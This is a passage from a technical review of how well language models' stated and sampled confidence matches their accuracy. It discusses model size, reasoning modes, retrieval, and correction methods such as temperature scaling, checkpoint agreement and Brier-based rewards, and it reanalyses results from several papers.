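As a stress test, Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes through the same data. Between the first and eighth passes, near-certain errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.391, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. The gap between the model's two highest token scores also widened. Qwen3-8B did not show the same runaway growth.

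In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods more directly. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, using the same data for each. They measured confidence with a variant of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are the results on TriviaQA without supporting documents.

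| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 0.191 | 0.869 |
| DPO | 53.3% | 0.172 | 0.851 |

The starting model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, gave mostly extreme confidences. Only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with about 82% after supervised fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning and DPO both improved ECE and AUROC over the starting model, though much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as having degraded the reliability of confidence.

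The training data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning therefore applied cross-entropy directly to the "Yes" and "No" probabilities that the researchers later tested, which favours calibration, as the theory predicts. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations lacks these labels and may not have the same benefit.

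## Comparisons across model size, reasoning and retrieval

Larger models usually have lower calibration error than smaller ones on factual questions. But they also answer more questions correctly, and higher accuracy by itself lowers the calibration error of an overconfident model. A comparison of two sizes can therefore reflect differences in knowledge more than in how well each model estimates whether its answers are correct. The same problem affects comparisons of models with and without a reasoning step or retrieved documents.

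### Evidence that larger models are better calibrated

Guo and colleagues found that a deep image classifier was worse calibrated than a small one, but Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for text generators. Increasing UnifiedQA from 3 to 11 billion parameters reduced its ECE from 0.095 to 0.067 on their first group of multiple-choice questions and from 0.222 to 0.175 on the harder group. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the image classifiers had too little training data for their size, whereas language models have enough text for a larger network to learn more facts and model the text better.

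Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar trend. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, calibration improved with training computation. Confidence was measured as the probability a model gave to a statement being true.

When asked to state their confidence in answers to SimpleQA questions, o1-preview and GPT-4o were better calibrated than their "mini" versions. He et al. found the same on Chinese SimpleQA, where they asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They also found that calibration improved with each increase in size across four Qwen2.5 models. All the models they tested were overconfident in answers with a stated confidence above 50%.

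| Models, from smaller to larger | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 3 and 11 billion | Multiple choice | 76.9%, 81.6% | ECE 0.095, 0.067 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 and 11 billion | Harder multiple choice | 43.7%, 47.9% | ECE 0.222, 0.175 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 8.6%, 38.2% | Better in the larger model |
| o1-mini, o1-preview | SimpleQA | 8.1%, 42.7% | Better in the larger model |
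| Qwen2.5, 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion | Chinese SimpleQA | 16.2%, 26.6%, 38.8%, 48.4% | Better at each larger size |

The accuracies for SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA come from the ordinary prompts, which don't ask the model for its confidence. Unanswered questions count as not correct.

In every row, the more accurate model is also better calibrated. This held on Chinese SimpleQA even though He and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and two other models to filter out easy questions, which should have made Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o look worse.

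Model size doesn't seem to affect the calibration of every kind of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found well-calibrated sampling confidence in nearly all base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

### How accuracy lowers the measured error

In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang and colleagues object to such comparisons with a simple case. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has an accuracy $a$ below $q$. Then

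$$\text{ECE} = q - a, \qquad \text{BS} = q^2 + a\,(1 - 2q)$$

If a model's confidence stays at $q = 0.9$ on every question, raising its accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers ECE from 0.5 to 0.2 and the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.25.

The effect doesn't depend on constant confidence. Let $\bar{c}^{+}$ be the average confidence on correct answers and $\bar{c}^{-}$ the average on wrong ones. If a model is overconfident in every bin, then

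$$\text{ECE} = \bar{c}^{-} - a\,(1 - \bar{c}^{+} + \bar{c}^{-})$$

If two models both average 0.9 confidence on their correct answers and 0.7 on their wrong ones, the model with 40% accuracy has an ECE of 0.38 and the one with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.14.

The accuracy gaps on SimpleQA are large enough for this effect to dominate. If GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both stated 80% for every answer, their calibration errors at the accuracies in the table would be about 0.71 and 0.42. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence and didn't report an ECE, but the same effect moves the larger model's points closer to the diagonal of that plot.

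This problem affects the UnifiedQA results less. Their ECE covers all the options for each question, so with four options it falls by only about half of any gain in accuracy. The 4.7-point accuracy gain on the first group would account for a fall of about 0.024, most of the observed 0.028. On the harder group, the 4.2-point gain would account for 0.021 of the observed 0.047, so the larger model's confidence probably improved there as well.

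Yang and colleagues tested how strong the effect is in practice with eight pairs of open-weight models on five question sets. Three pairs differed in size and five in how much the models reasoned. The larger the accuracy gap within a pair, the lower the more accurate model's ECE tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.67 over the 40 combinations of pair and question set.

### Three comparisons that control for accuracy

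Their remedy, which they call accuracy-controlled evaluation, compares two models in three ways. For example, it can compare the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, which answered 41.4% and 71.7% of 1,500 TriviaQA questions correctly. Each model received each question again with its own response and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

One control keeps only the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. For this pair, that left 1,003 questions. The published accuracies imply that both models were right on about 600 and wrong on about 403, so each had an accuracy of about 60% on these questions. On nearly all the discarded questions, only the larger model was right.

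Another control keeps every question but changes the weights. To evaluate the larger model at the smaller one's accuracy, it gives each of the larger model's answers the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} 0.414 / 0.717 \approx 0.58 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.586 / 0.283 \approx 2.07 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The larger model's right answers then make up 41.4% of the total weight.

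The remaining control pools both models' answers to each question and asks each model for its confidence in every answer. This measures how well each model judges the same set of answers, including some it wouldn't have given.

The table shows the ECE of stated confidence on TriviaQA for two of the size pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | No control | Both right or both wrong | Reweighted | Shared answers |
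|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.7% | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 0.299 | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1% | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.295 | 0.188 |

Without a control, Qwen2.5-72B has a clear advantage over the smaller Qwen model. The advantage disappears on questions where both models were right or both were wrong, and after reweighting, the smaller model does better by 0.072. The two Llama models are almost equal under both controls. On shared answers, both larger models keep an advantage. The order of the Qwen models also reversed on GPQA Diamond, an expert-level multiple-choice test. The larger model had the lower ECE before any control (0.412 versus 0.548), but the smaller model had the lower ECE on questions where both were right or both were wrong (0.521 versus 0.546).

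In the third size pair, gpt-oss-120b leads gpt-oss-20b under every control on TriviaQA. However, the published controlled values are identical to those in separate comparisons of low and high reasoning effort, which should have used different sets of shared questions. These values therefore do not appear to compare the two sizes under matched conditions.

Yang and colleagues use "ranking reversal" to mean a change in which of two models looks better calibrated. They made 720 comparisons from the eight pairs and five question sets, using three kinds of confidence, two measures (ECE and the Brier score) and the three controls. The ranking reversed in 265 (37%). For the size pairs, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% depending on the kind of confidence, the measure and the control. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

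For ECE, at least one of the three controls reversed the ranking in 86 of 120 cases. This count overstates the problem, because each ranking had three chances to reverse and some of the differences were tiny. In a stricter count, Yang and colleagues required the 95% confidence intervals before and after a control to lie entirely on opposite sides of zero. Only 31 of the 120 cases met this standard, but that is still about a quarter, too many to ignore when a paper ranks models by ECE alone.

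The study covers only open-weight models, and Yang and colleagues call for tests on proprietary ones. They graded TriviaQA by exact match against a list of accepted names, which can mark correct answers wrong. The accuracies come from a single run at temperature 1.

### How the controls treat calibrated models

Two of the controls have a more serious weakness because they select or weight answers based on their correctness. This can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Filtering a question set by a model's mistakes can have the same effect.

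Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and has a confidence of 0.4 on every question. A large model answers the same 40 and another 30 correctly, and has a confidence of 0.7 on every question. Both have an ECE of 0. Keeping only the questions on which their outcomes match leaves 40 that both got right and 30 that both got wrong, for an accuracy of 57%. The large model now appears overconfident by 0.13 and the small one underconfident by 0.17. Reweighting the questions to lower the large model's accuracy to 40% has a larger effect, raising its ECE from 0 to 0.30 because its confidence stays at 0.7.

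Reweighting assumes that a model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers would stay the same if its accuracy fell, as Yang and colleagues state. But a model that recognised harder questions would lower its confidence on them, whether or not its answers were right, and that ability is much of what a calibration test is meant to measure.

The published Brier scores for the Qwen pair, before and after reweighting, imply that the 72-billion-parameter model had an average squared error of about 0.64 on its wrong answers. The smaller model's average on its wrong answers can't have been higher than 0.53, given its overall score of 0.312. So the larger model was more confident in its mistakes. The invented calibrated models show the same pattern, with squared errors of 0.49 and 0.16 on wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model is less well calibrated.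 A model that is usually right should have fairly high confidence in most of its answers, including the wrong ones.

The comparison on shared answers doesn't have this problem, because both models judge the same answers and a calibrated judge would have an ECE of 0. Yang and colleagues still recommend reweighting as the default and treat the shared answers as a diagnostic, partly because judging another model's answer is a different task from rating one's own. The shared answers seem to be stronger evidence on whether larger models judge answers better, and on TriviaQA the larger Qwen and Llama models did better on them with both stated confidence and P(True).

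Sampling confidence gives the opposite result on the shared answers, with an ECE of 0.078 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.224 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Differences in wording may be one reason. If a model almost always writes "the Tigris", its samples may give little support to another model's equally correct "Tigris River".

### The error that a user meets

Someone who uses one model and takes its percentages at face value is affected by the uncontrolled error. On questions like those in TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B's stated confidence was off by 0.206 on average, compared with 0.328 for the smaller model. Whether the improvement came from better judgement or more knowledge makes no difference to this user. If two models always state 90% confidence, the one with 70% accuracy is better calibrated than the one with 40%, because its stated confidence is closer to its actual accuracy.

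The controls matter more for predicting what happens on other questions. If a model has a low calibration error only because it knows most of the answers, the error will rise when the questions get harder. For example, if its stated confidence stays near 0.9 while its accuracy falls from 85% on an old trivia set to 45% on a newer one, its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.45. A model that adjusts its confidence to the question would keep a low error on both sets. Testing one model on easy and hard questions can distinguish these cases without matching it with another model.

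Reporting accuracy and the score of a constant-confidence baseline alongside ECE removes much of the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues present their controls as an addition to the usual measures, not a replacement.

### Ranking right and wrong answers at different sizes

AUROC avoids the accuracy problem in another way, because it is unaffected by the proportions of right and wrong answers. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler reported in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (September 2026) that AUROC hardly depends on model size.

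The researchers tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1, on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. The models wrote out answers instead of choosing a letter, and gpt-oss-120b graded them. For each question, the researchers sampled up to four different answers and scored them in several ways. Some methods used the probability of the answer itself. Others asked the model to pick its best answer or, as in P(True), to judge whether one answer was acceptable. Two methods also offered "none of the above" and treated a high probability for that option as a sign of doubt. Adding this option improved AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for the largest and smallest models.

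The table shows the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC that each model reached with any of the nine methods.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.6%, 0.71 | 64.3%, 0.62 | 45.1%, 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.4%, 0.69 | 65.3%, 0.65 | 43.6%, 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.4%, 0.73 | 52.0%, 0.69 | 31.7%, 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50.9%, 0.73 | 41.6%, 0.70 | 20.8%, 0.70 |
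| Ministral-3-3B | 40.0%, 0.62 | 36.1%, 0.72 | 21.5%, 0.74 |

Accuracy mostly falls with size, while AUROC stays between 0.62 and 0.74 without a clear trend. The most accurate model on a question set never had the highest AUROC.

Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results raises every figure and hides the methods that fail. With P(True) alone, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three sets, no better than chance. But larger models still have no consistent advantage when all models are compared on the same method. With one of the "none of the above" methods, GPT-4.1 did better than Ministral-3-3B on TruthfulQA (0.63 against 0.56) but worse on MMLU (0.62 against 0.72) and MedMCQA (0.66 against 0.74).

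The five models come from four developers and differ in much more than size, so the study can't isolate the effect of size as well as a study of a single model family could. None of the question sets is ordinary trivia. Kapikiran and colleagues describe AUROC as a measure of calibration, but it measures only discrimination.

A small model may rank its answers as well as a large one, as measured by AUROC, and still be wrong most of the time when it is confident. Suppose both models have high confidence in 70% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones, and low confidence in the rest, which gives each an AUROC of 0.70. If the large model is right on 70% of all questions and the small one on 20%, then 84% of the large model's high-confidence answers are correct, compared with 37% of the small model's.

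### Thinking before answering

Studies in 2025 reached different conclusions about how reasoning before an answer, which developers often call thinking, affects calibration. Yang and colleagues summarise work by Yoon and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues as showing that reasoning models are often better calibrated on tasks that require reasoning, with more mixed results on factual questions. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, reports that too much reasoning makes calibration worse. Theory doesn't settle the question because it predicts only that chain of thought can make sampling confidence miscalibrated.

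The comparisons by Yang and colleagues help explain the disagreement. Qwen3 has a switch that turns thinking on or off, and the gpt-oss models have a setting for low or high reasoning effort, so the same model can be tested in both modes. The table gives ECE on TriviaQA. The "Shared" columns cover only the questions where the model was right in both modes or wrong in both.

| Model and mode | Accuracy | Stated | Stated, shared | Sampling | Sampling, shared |
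|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 45.3% | 0.452 | 0.396 | 0.119 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 60.3% | 0.338 | 0.402 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 54.1% | 0.251 | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 64.5% | 0.289 | 0.317 | 0.113 | 0.082 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 52.0% | 0.222 | 0.191 | 0.133 | 0.147 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 60.3% | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
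| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 74.9% | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 78.8% | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.102 |

Before any control, thinking lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence by 0.114, but this improvement disappeared on the shared questions. In the other three models, more thinking raised the error even without a control. These three results are the most informative for stated confidence because accuracy also rose, which should have lowered the error. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, but its ECE also rose, from 0.251 to 0.289. Even without a control, this implies that its stated confidence rose by more than its accuracy.

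FreshQA, the other factual set in the study, shows the same pattern. Thinking lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B and raised it for the other three models, with the largest increase for Qwen3-32B, from 0.376 to 0.528.

On the three sets that require reasoning (GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro), by contrast, thinking reduced the ECE of stated confidence in all 12 combinations of model and question set, although some reductions were negligible. Much of this came from large gains in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveBench rose from 38.5% to 77.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.554 to 0.160. On questions with shared outcomes, thinking raised the calibration error in nine of the 12 combinations. That control has the same weakness here, so the nine cases don't prove that thinking made the models' judgement worse.

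A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model solve a puzzle but can't supply a missing fact. If a model lacks the year of an exhibition, a long chain of thought may produce reasons for a guess, and those reasons are then part of the input when the model states its confidence. Yang and colleagues included each model's full response, not just its short answer, when they asked for confidence. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. A test would require asking for confidence both with and without the reasoning in the input.

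Sampling confidence fared better than stated confidence. On TriviaQA, its ECE on shared questions fell with thinking in all four models, though only from 0.104 to 0.102 in gpt-oss-120b. Results without the shared-question control were mixed. Yang and colleagues defined sampling confidence as the share of ten answers that matched the first, including the first itself. This makes the score slightly too high, so an answer with a true probability of 0.1 gets an average score of 0.19. The bias is present with and without thinking, but it is larger where answers vary more.

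Any claim that reasoning improves or harms calibration therefore needs to specify the task and the kind of confidence. For factual questions, these results give little reason to trust a model's stated percentage more when it has reasoned at length.

### Retrieved documents

With retrieval, a model can take facts from documents that a search system adds to the prompt, which reduces the differences in accuracy that complicate comparisons by size. On Chinese SimpleQA, GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-3B fell from 42.4 points to 9.3 with retrieval, on a score that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. If most of the larger model's advantage in calibration came from accuracy, retrieval should shrink that advantage too. Chinese SimpleQA measures the effect of retrieval on accuracy but not on confidence.

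Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration in 2020 with a simple search system. The system found the Wikipedia article that best matched the words of the question and added the article's first three sentences to the input. As in their other tests, the questions came with answer options or a passage, and the researchers calculated ECE over all the candidate answers. The results below are without and with the added text.

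| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | Multiple choice | 76.9% → 74.4% | 0.057 → 0.051 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | Harder multiple choice | 43.1% → 43.2% | 0.144 → 0.130 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | Span from a passage | 40.1% → 40.8% | 0.114 → 0.110 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | Multiple choice | 81.9% → 81.2% | 0.034 → 0.031 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | Harder multiple choice | 48.5% → 49.3% | 0.107 → 0.090 |
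| BART, 0.4 billion | Multiple choice | 63.2% → 60.0% | 0.090 → 0.089 |
| GPT-2, 0.7 billion | Multiple choice | 45.0% → 44.1% | 0.123 → 0.126 |

For the multiple-choice rows, the researchers had already trained the models to separate the scores of right and wrong options, so the starting errors are lower than the original ones.

The added text reduced ECE in six of the seven rows, but never by more than 0.017. Greater accuracy can't explain every reduction, because accuracy fell in three of the six. In the first row, accuracy fell by 2.5 points while ECE fell slightly. If the model was overconfident throughout, its confidence must have dropped by more than its accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the documents give a model extra evidence about the question. But the first three sentences of an article often won't contain the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a model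 would do with a page that contains it.

Models seem to be better calibrated when they can see a passage containing the answer. Lamb and colleagues found good calibration on SQuAD, which supplies such passages. But SQuAD also differs in other ways from the datasets their models answered from memory, so the passage may not be the only cause.

Documents from a search system are less dependable, and models can remain very overconfident when given them. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions from Natural Questions with accompanying documents and told it to write "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a response. On the questions it answered, the model had an ECE of 0.318. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, but many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

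The choice of measure may account for some of this error. Predictable words raise the average token probability, just as they raise the length-corrected answer probability, although the effect is smaller for the short answers these questions require. There is also no comparable measurement without documents, so the result shows that reading documents doesn't guarantee calibration, but not that the documents caused the overconfidence.

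Retrieval can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. Suppose a model answers from memory with 50% accuracy and a calibrated sampling confidence of 0.5. It then receives a document for each question and always copies the document's answer. If 70% of the documents give the right answer, accuracy rises to 70%. But repeated samples now always agree, so sampling confidence rises to 1 and ECE rises from 0 to 0.30.

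In this example, a page that wrongly places Baghdad on the Euphrates produces the same agreement as a correct one. Repeated sampling measures how firmly the model follows the page, not whether the page is right. A real model may not follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, and its confidence might then fall. To measure this, researchers would have to record the model's confidence on the same questions with no document, a correct document, an irrelevant one and a misleading one. Jiang and colleagues varied only whether the text was present.

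The search systems of 2022 had a related fault. The confidence of Si and colleagues' reader stayed high on question sets where it was usually wrong. A language model can also express doubt by declining to answer or stating a low percentage, but the Llama-3 result shows that it may not do so even when the instructions offer those options.

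## Experiments in correcting and training confidence

Some methods adjust a miscalibrated model's confidence without changing the model, while others train the model to give better confidences. Both kinds can lower ECE just by moving average confidence closer to accuracy, without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A fall in ECE therefore means little without a measure of discrimination.

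### Temperature scaling on Natural Questions

Si and colleagues tested temperature scaling on their Wikipedia search system, whose confidences were far too high. The system's candidate spans may include several correct answers or none, which rules out the usual way of fitting the temperature. They instead chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on a development set from Natural Questions, then applied it to all four question sets. The table below shows the results with joint scoring, before and after scaling. Its last two columns use the same equations as the earlier table for this system.

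| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | MacroCE | Confidence when correct | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.9% | 0.271 → 0.040 | 0.436 → 0.425 | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.56 → 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 0.254 → 0.064 | 0.451 → 0.443 | 0.66 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.26 |
| HotpotQA | 24.9% | 0.410 → 0.125 | 0.457 → 0.455 | 0.72 → 0.44 | 0.64 → 0.35 |
| SQuAD | 12.4% | 0.417 → 0.124 | 0.395 → 0.397 | 0.72 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.22 |

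On Natural Questions, scaling removed 85% of the ECE and lowered the system's average confidence from 0.60 to 0.33, almost exactly its accuracy. It hardly changed MacroCE, which depends only on the difference between the last two columns. Both of those averages fell by about 0.27, so the difference grew only from 0.13 to 0.15.

The difference can change slightly because temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. In the earlier Tigris example, with one rival answer, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. An answer with a score of 4.5 and nine rivals at 0 starts higher, at 0.91, but drops to 0.51. This reordering does not necessarily favour correct answers, and MacroCE rose slightly on SQuAD.

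The temperature also suited Natural Questions better than the other sets. On SQuAD, the scaled system still had an average confidence of 0.25, twice its accuracy. Si and colleagues made the problem more extreme by resampling predictions so that accuracy was 90% on the development set and 10% on the test set. The best temperature for the development set was 0.47, which sharpens probabilities, and it raised the test ECE from 0.70 to 0.81. When they swapped the two accuracies, the fitted temperature was 10 and raised the test ECE from 0.08 to 0.64. Resampling by correctness exaggerates the problem, as reweighting does in comparisons of model size. The exaggeration is smaller for this system because its confidence hardly changed with question difficulty.

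### Agreement among training checkpoints

Si and colleagues concluded that the final model's scores don't contain enough information to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their method, ConsCal, instead uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. It counts how many of five checkpoints give the same answer as the final model. If the count exceeds a threshold chosen on a development set, the confidence is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

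MacroCE favours all-or-nothing confidences, so part of any gain could come from outputting only 1 or 0. A baseline that uses a threshold to convert the system's original confidences to 1 or 0 is therefore a useful comparison. Si and colleagues also tested two variants of ConsCal. One reports the share of checkpoints that agree, and the other replaces the checkpoints with five separately trained models and takes a majority vote.

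| Method | Natural Questions: ECE, MacroCE | HotpotQA: ECE, MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.304, 0.445 | 0.444, 0.462 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.047, 0.425 | 0.137, 0.456 |
| Original confidence, rounded to 1 or 0 | 0.380, 0.415 | 0.386, 0.444 |
| Checkpoint agreement, 1 or 0 | 0.331, 0.317 | 0.413, 0.390 |
| Checkpoint agreement, as a share | 0.267, 0.355 | 0.359, 0.407 |
| Five separate models, 1 or 0 | 0.290, 0.322 | 0.319, 0.410 |

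Rounding the original confidences explains only a small part of the improvement on Natural Questions, and the version that uses the share of agreeing checkpoints as its confidence does well without rounding. Checkpoint agreement therefore improves discrimination. When every confidence is 0 or 1, AUROC equals 1 minus MacroCE, so it is about 0.68 for ConsCal and 0.59 for the rounded baseline.

However, ConsCal's output is badly misleading as a probability. The published averages imply that it gives full confidence to about half of all answers on Natural Questions, and that only 52% of those are right. Its ECE is slightly worse than with no correction. A user could treat its two values as "more likely" and "less likely" to be correct. Replacing each value with the accuracy of the answers given that value on a development set would lower the calibration error without losing discrimination.

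Using 9 or 17 checkpoints instead of 5 made little difference. Using five separate models instead of checkpoints worked nearly as well on Natural Questions, but takes five times as much training. ConsCal needs no extra training, but it does need the saved checkpoints, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

### Several corrections at once

Jiang and colleagues reduced the ECE of UnifiedQA, the 3-billion-parameter text generator, from 0.095 to 0.044 on multiple-choice questions by combining four methods. One of them changed the model. They trained it further on questions with known options, using a loss that compares the score $s(y)$ of the correct option with the score of each wrong option $y'$:

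$$L = \sum_{y' \neq y} \max\big(0,\; m + s(y') - s(y)\big)$$

Once the correct option leads every other by the margin $m$, the loss is zero and training stops pushing the scores apart. This step alone reduced ECE to 0.057 and accounted for three-quarters of the total improvement. Unlike temperature scaling, training can also change which answer the model picks. In the example about oxygen and sugar, UnifiedQA gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00, but the retrained model gave "photosynthesis" 0.83 and "respiration" 0.14.

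The remaining methods leave the model unchanged. Besides temperature scaling and adding text from Wikipedia, Jiang and colleagues translated each option into German and back to get paraphrases, then added up the probabilities of the different wordings. They also tried decision trees, which predict correctness from the model's confidence, the lengths of the question and answer, and how predictable the question is to the model. The table shows ECE over all the candidate answers.

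| Correction | Multiple choice | Harder multiple choice | Span from a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| Further training | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| Decision trees | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| Paraphrases | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Temperature, paraphrases and added text | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

The methods in the last four rows start from the retrained model in the two multiple-choice columns and from the original model in the span column. Temperature scaling alone did slightly better than the combination on the harder questions. No method helped much with spans, perhaps because a program had generated the candidates and the model's probabilities were already spread more widely over them.

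Jiang and colleagues fitted the temperature on one group of question sets and tested it on another. The fitted value was 1.35, but the best value for the test sets would have been 1.13. With two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.93 at a temperature of 1.13 and 0.90 at 1.35. The higher temperature flattened the probabilities too much, so high-confidence answers went from overconfident to underconfident. At 1.13, the reliability diagram was almost perfect. The mismatch was mild and the correction still helped, but both groups were multiple-choice questions on broadly similar subjects.

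### Calibrators that use the question and the retriever

A calibrator is a separate small model that predicts whether an answer is correct. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) gave their calibrator the answering model's confidence and a summary of the question and passage. The summary is the average of the answering model's last-layer token vectors. The calibrator's decision trees learn from graded answers which combinations of these numbers are associated with errors.

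Zhang, Gong and Choi tested two systems on the open version of Natural Questions. For a Wikipedia search system with 41.0% accuracy, the summary raised AUROC from 0.745, for a calibrator that had only the system's normalised scores, to 0.787. For a small T5 model that answered from memory with 25.5% accuracy, AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.929. (They describe the measure using a different curve, but treat higher values as better, as with AUROC.) These are gains in discrimination, but they did not compute ECE, so the results don't show whether the calibrator's probabilities matched how often the answers were correct.

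Zhang, Gong and Choi also built a calibrator for reading tests, where the passage comes with the question, that had no access to the answering model's internals. It encoded the question and passage with a standard BERT model and correctly classified 63.5% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 58.2% for a calibrator that used the answering model's confidence. They suggest that the question and passage may be more informative than the confidence. But this test mixed SQuAD with HotpotQA, and their plot of the encodings shows that the two datasets are easy to tell apart, while right and wrong answers are not. A calibrator could therefore do fairly well by identifying which dataset a question came from and learning that one is harder.

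The gains were smaller when the training questions differed from the test questions. On passages with a misleading sentence added to the end, the best calibrator raised AUROC from 0.537 to 0.652 after training on similar passages. When it trained on ordinary passages instead, it raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.551.

A search system can go wrong in its choice of documents or in its reading of them. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, write its probability for an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as

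$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{D} P(D \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, D)$$

where $D$ is a set of retrieved documents. The first factor is the retriever's confidence and the second is the reader's. They gave each factor its own temperature and fitted both together, so that the final answer's probability would be as accurate as possible. The choice of the top ten documents is all or nothing, which rules out the usual gradual fitting, so they replaced it during fitting with a softened, randomised choice.

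The table gives ECE on Natural Questions for a system that extracts spans and one that generates answers from the retrieved documents. The decision trees here use the raw scores of the system's three best predictions.

| Part corrected | Spans: temperature | Spans: decision trees | Generator: temperature | Generator: decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Reader only | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.473 | 0.054 |
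| Retriever and reader, separately | 0.103 | 0.127 | 0.335 | 0.114 |
| Retriever and reader, together | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.042 |

Fitting the retriever and reader together gave the lowest error in every column. Fitting them separately often did worse than correcting the reader alone. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the retriever's training labels, which count a document as relevant if it contains the answer string. If England won a world cup and the question asks who won, a page that says the tournament will take place in England counts as relevant.

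They also argue that the retriever's confidence helps when the retriever finds the wrong page, because the reader has trained mostly on pages that contain the answer. Their examples support this only in part. Asked how many episodes of "Corrie" there were, the system found a page on a different television series, and joint temperature scaling lowered its confidence from 0.49 to 0.22. But the retriever's confidence stayed at 0.99, so the whole reduction came from the reader.

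Some of the improvement comes from lowering confidence overall. With decision trees, the generator's confidence fell by 46% on wrong answers and by 38% on right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that every correction also improved the ranking of answers somewhat, but those gains were far smaller than the falls in ECE.

A calibrator with many features can still be poorly calibrated. When Si and colleagues added one to their search system, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.304 to 0.523. They trained the calibrator on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but only about a third of the system's answers were right, which probably explains part of the calibrator's overconfidence.

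### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can improve the confidence that language models state in their answers. Let $z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. If the reward is only $z$, it doesn't depend on $c$, so "Tigris, 100%" and "Tigris, 20%" receive the same reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the formula as

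$$r = z - (c - z)^2$$

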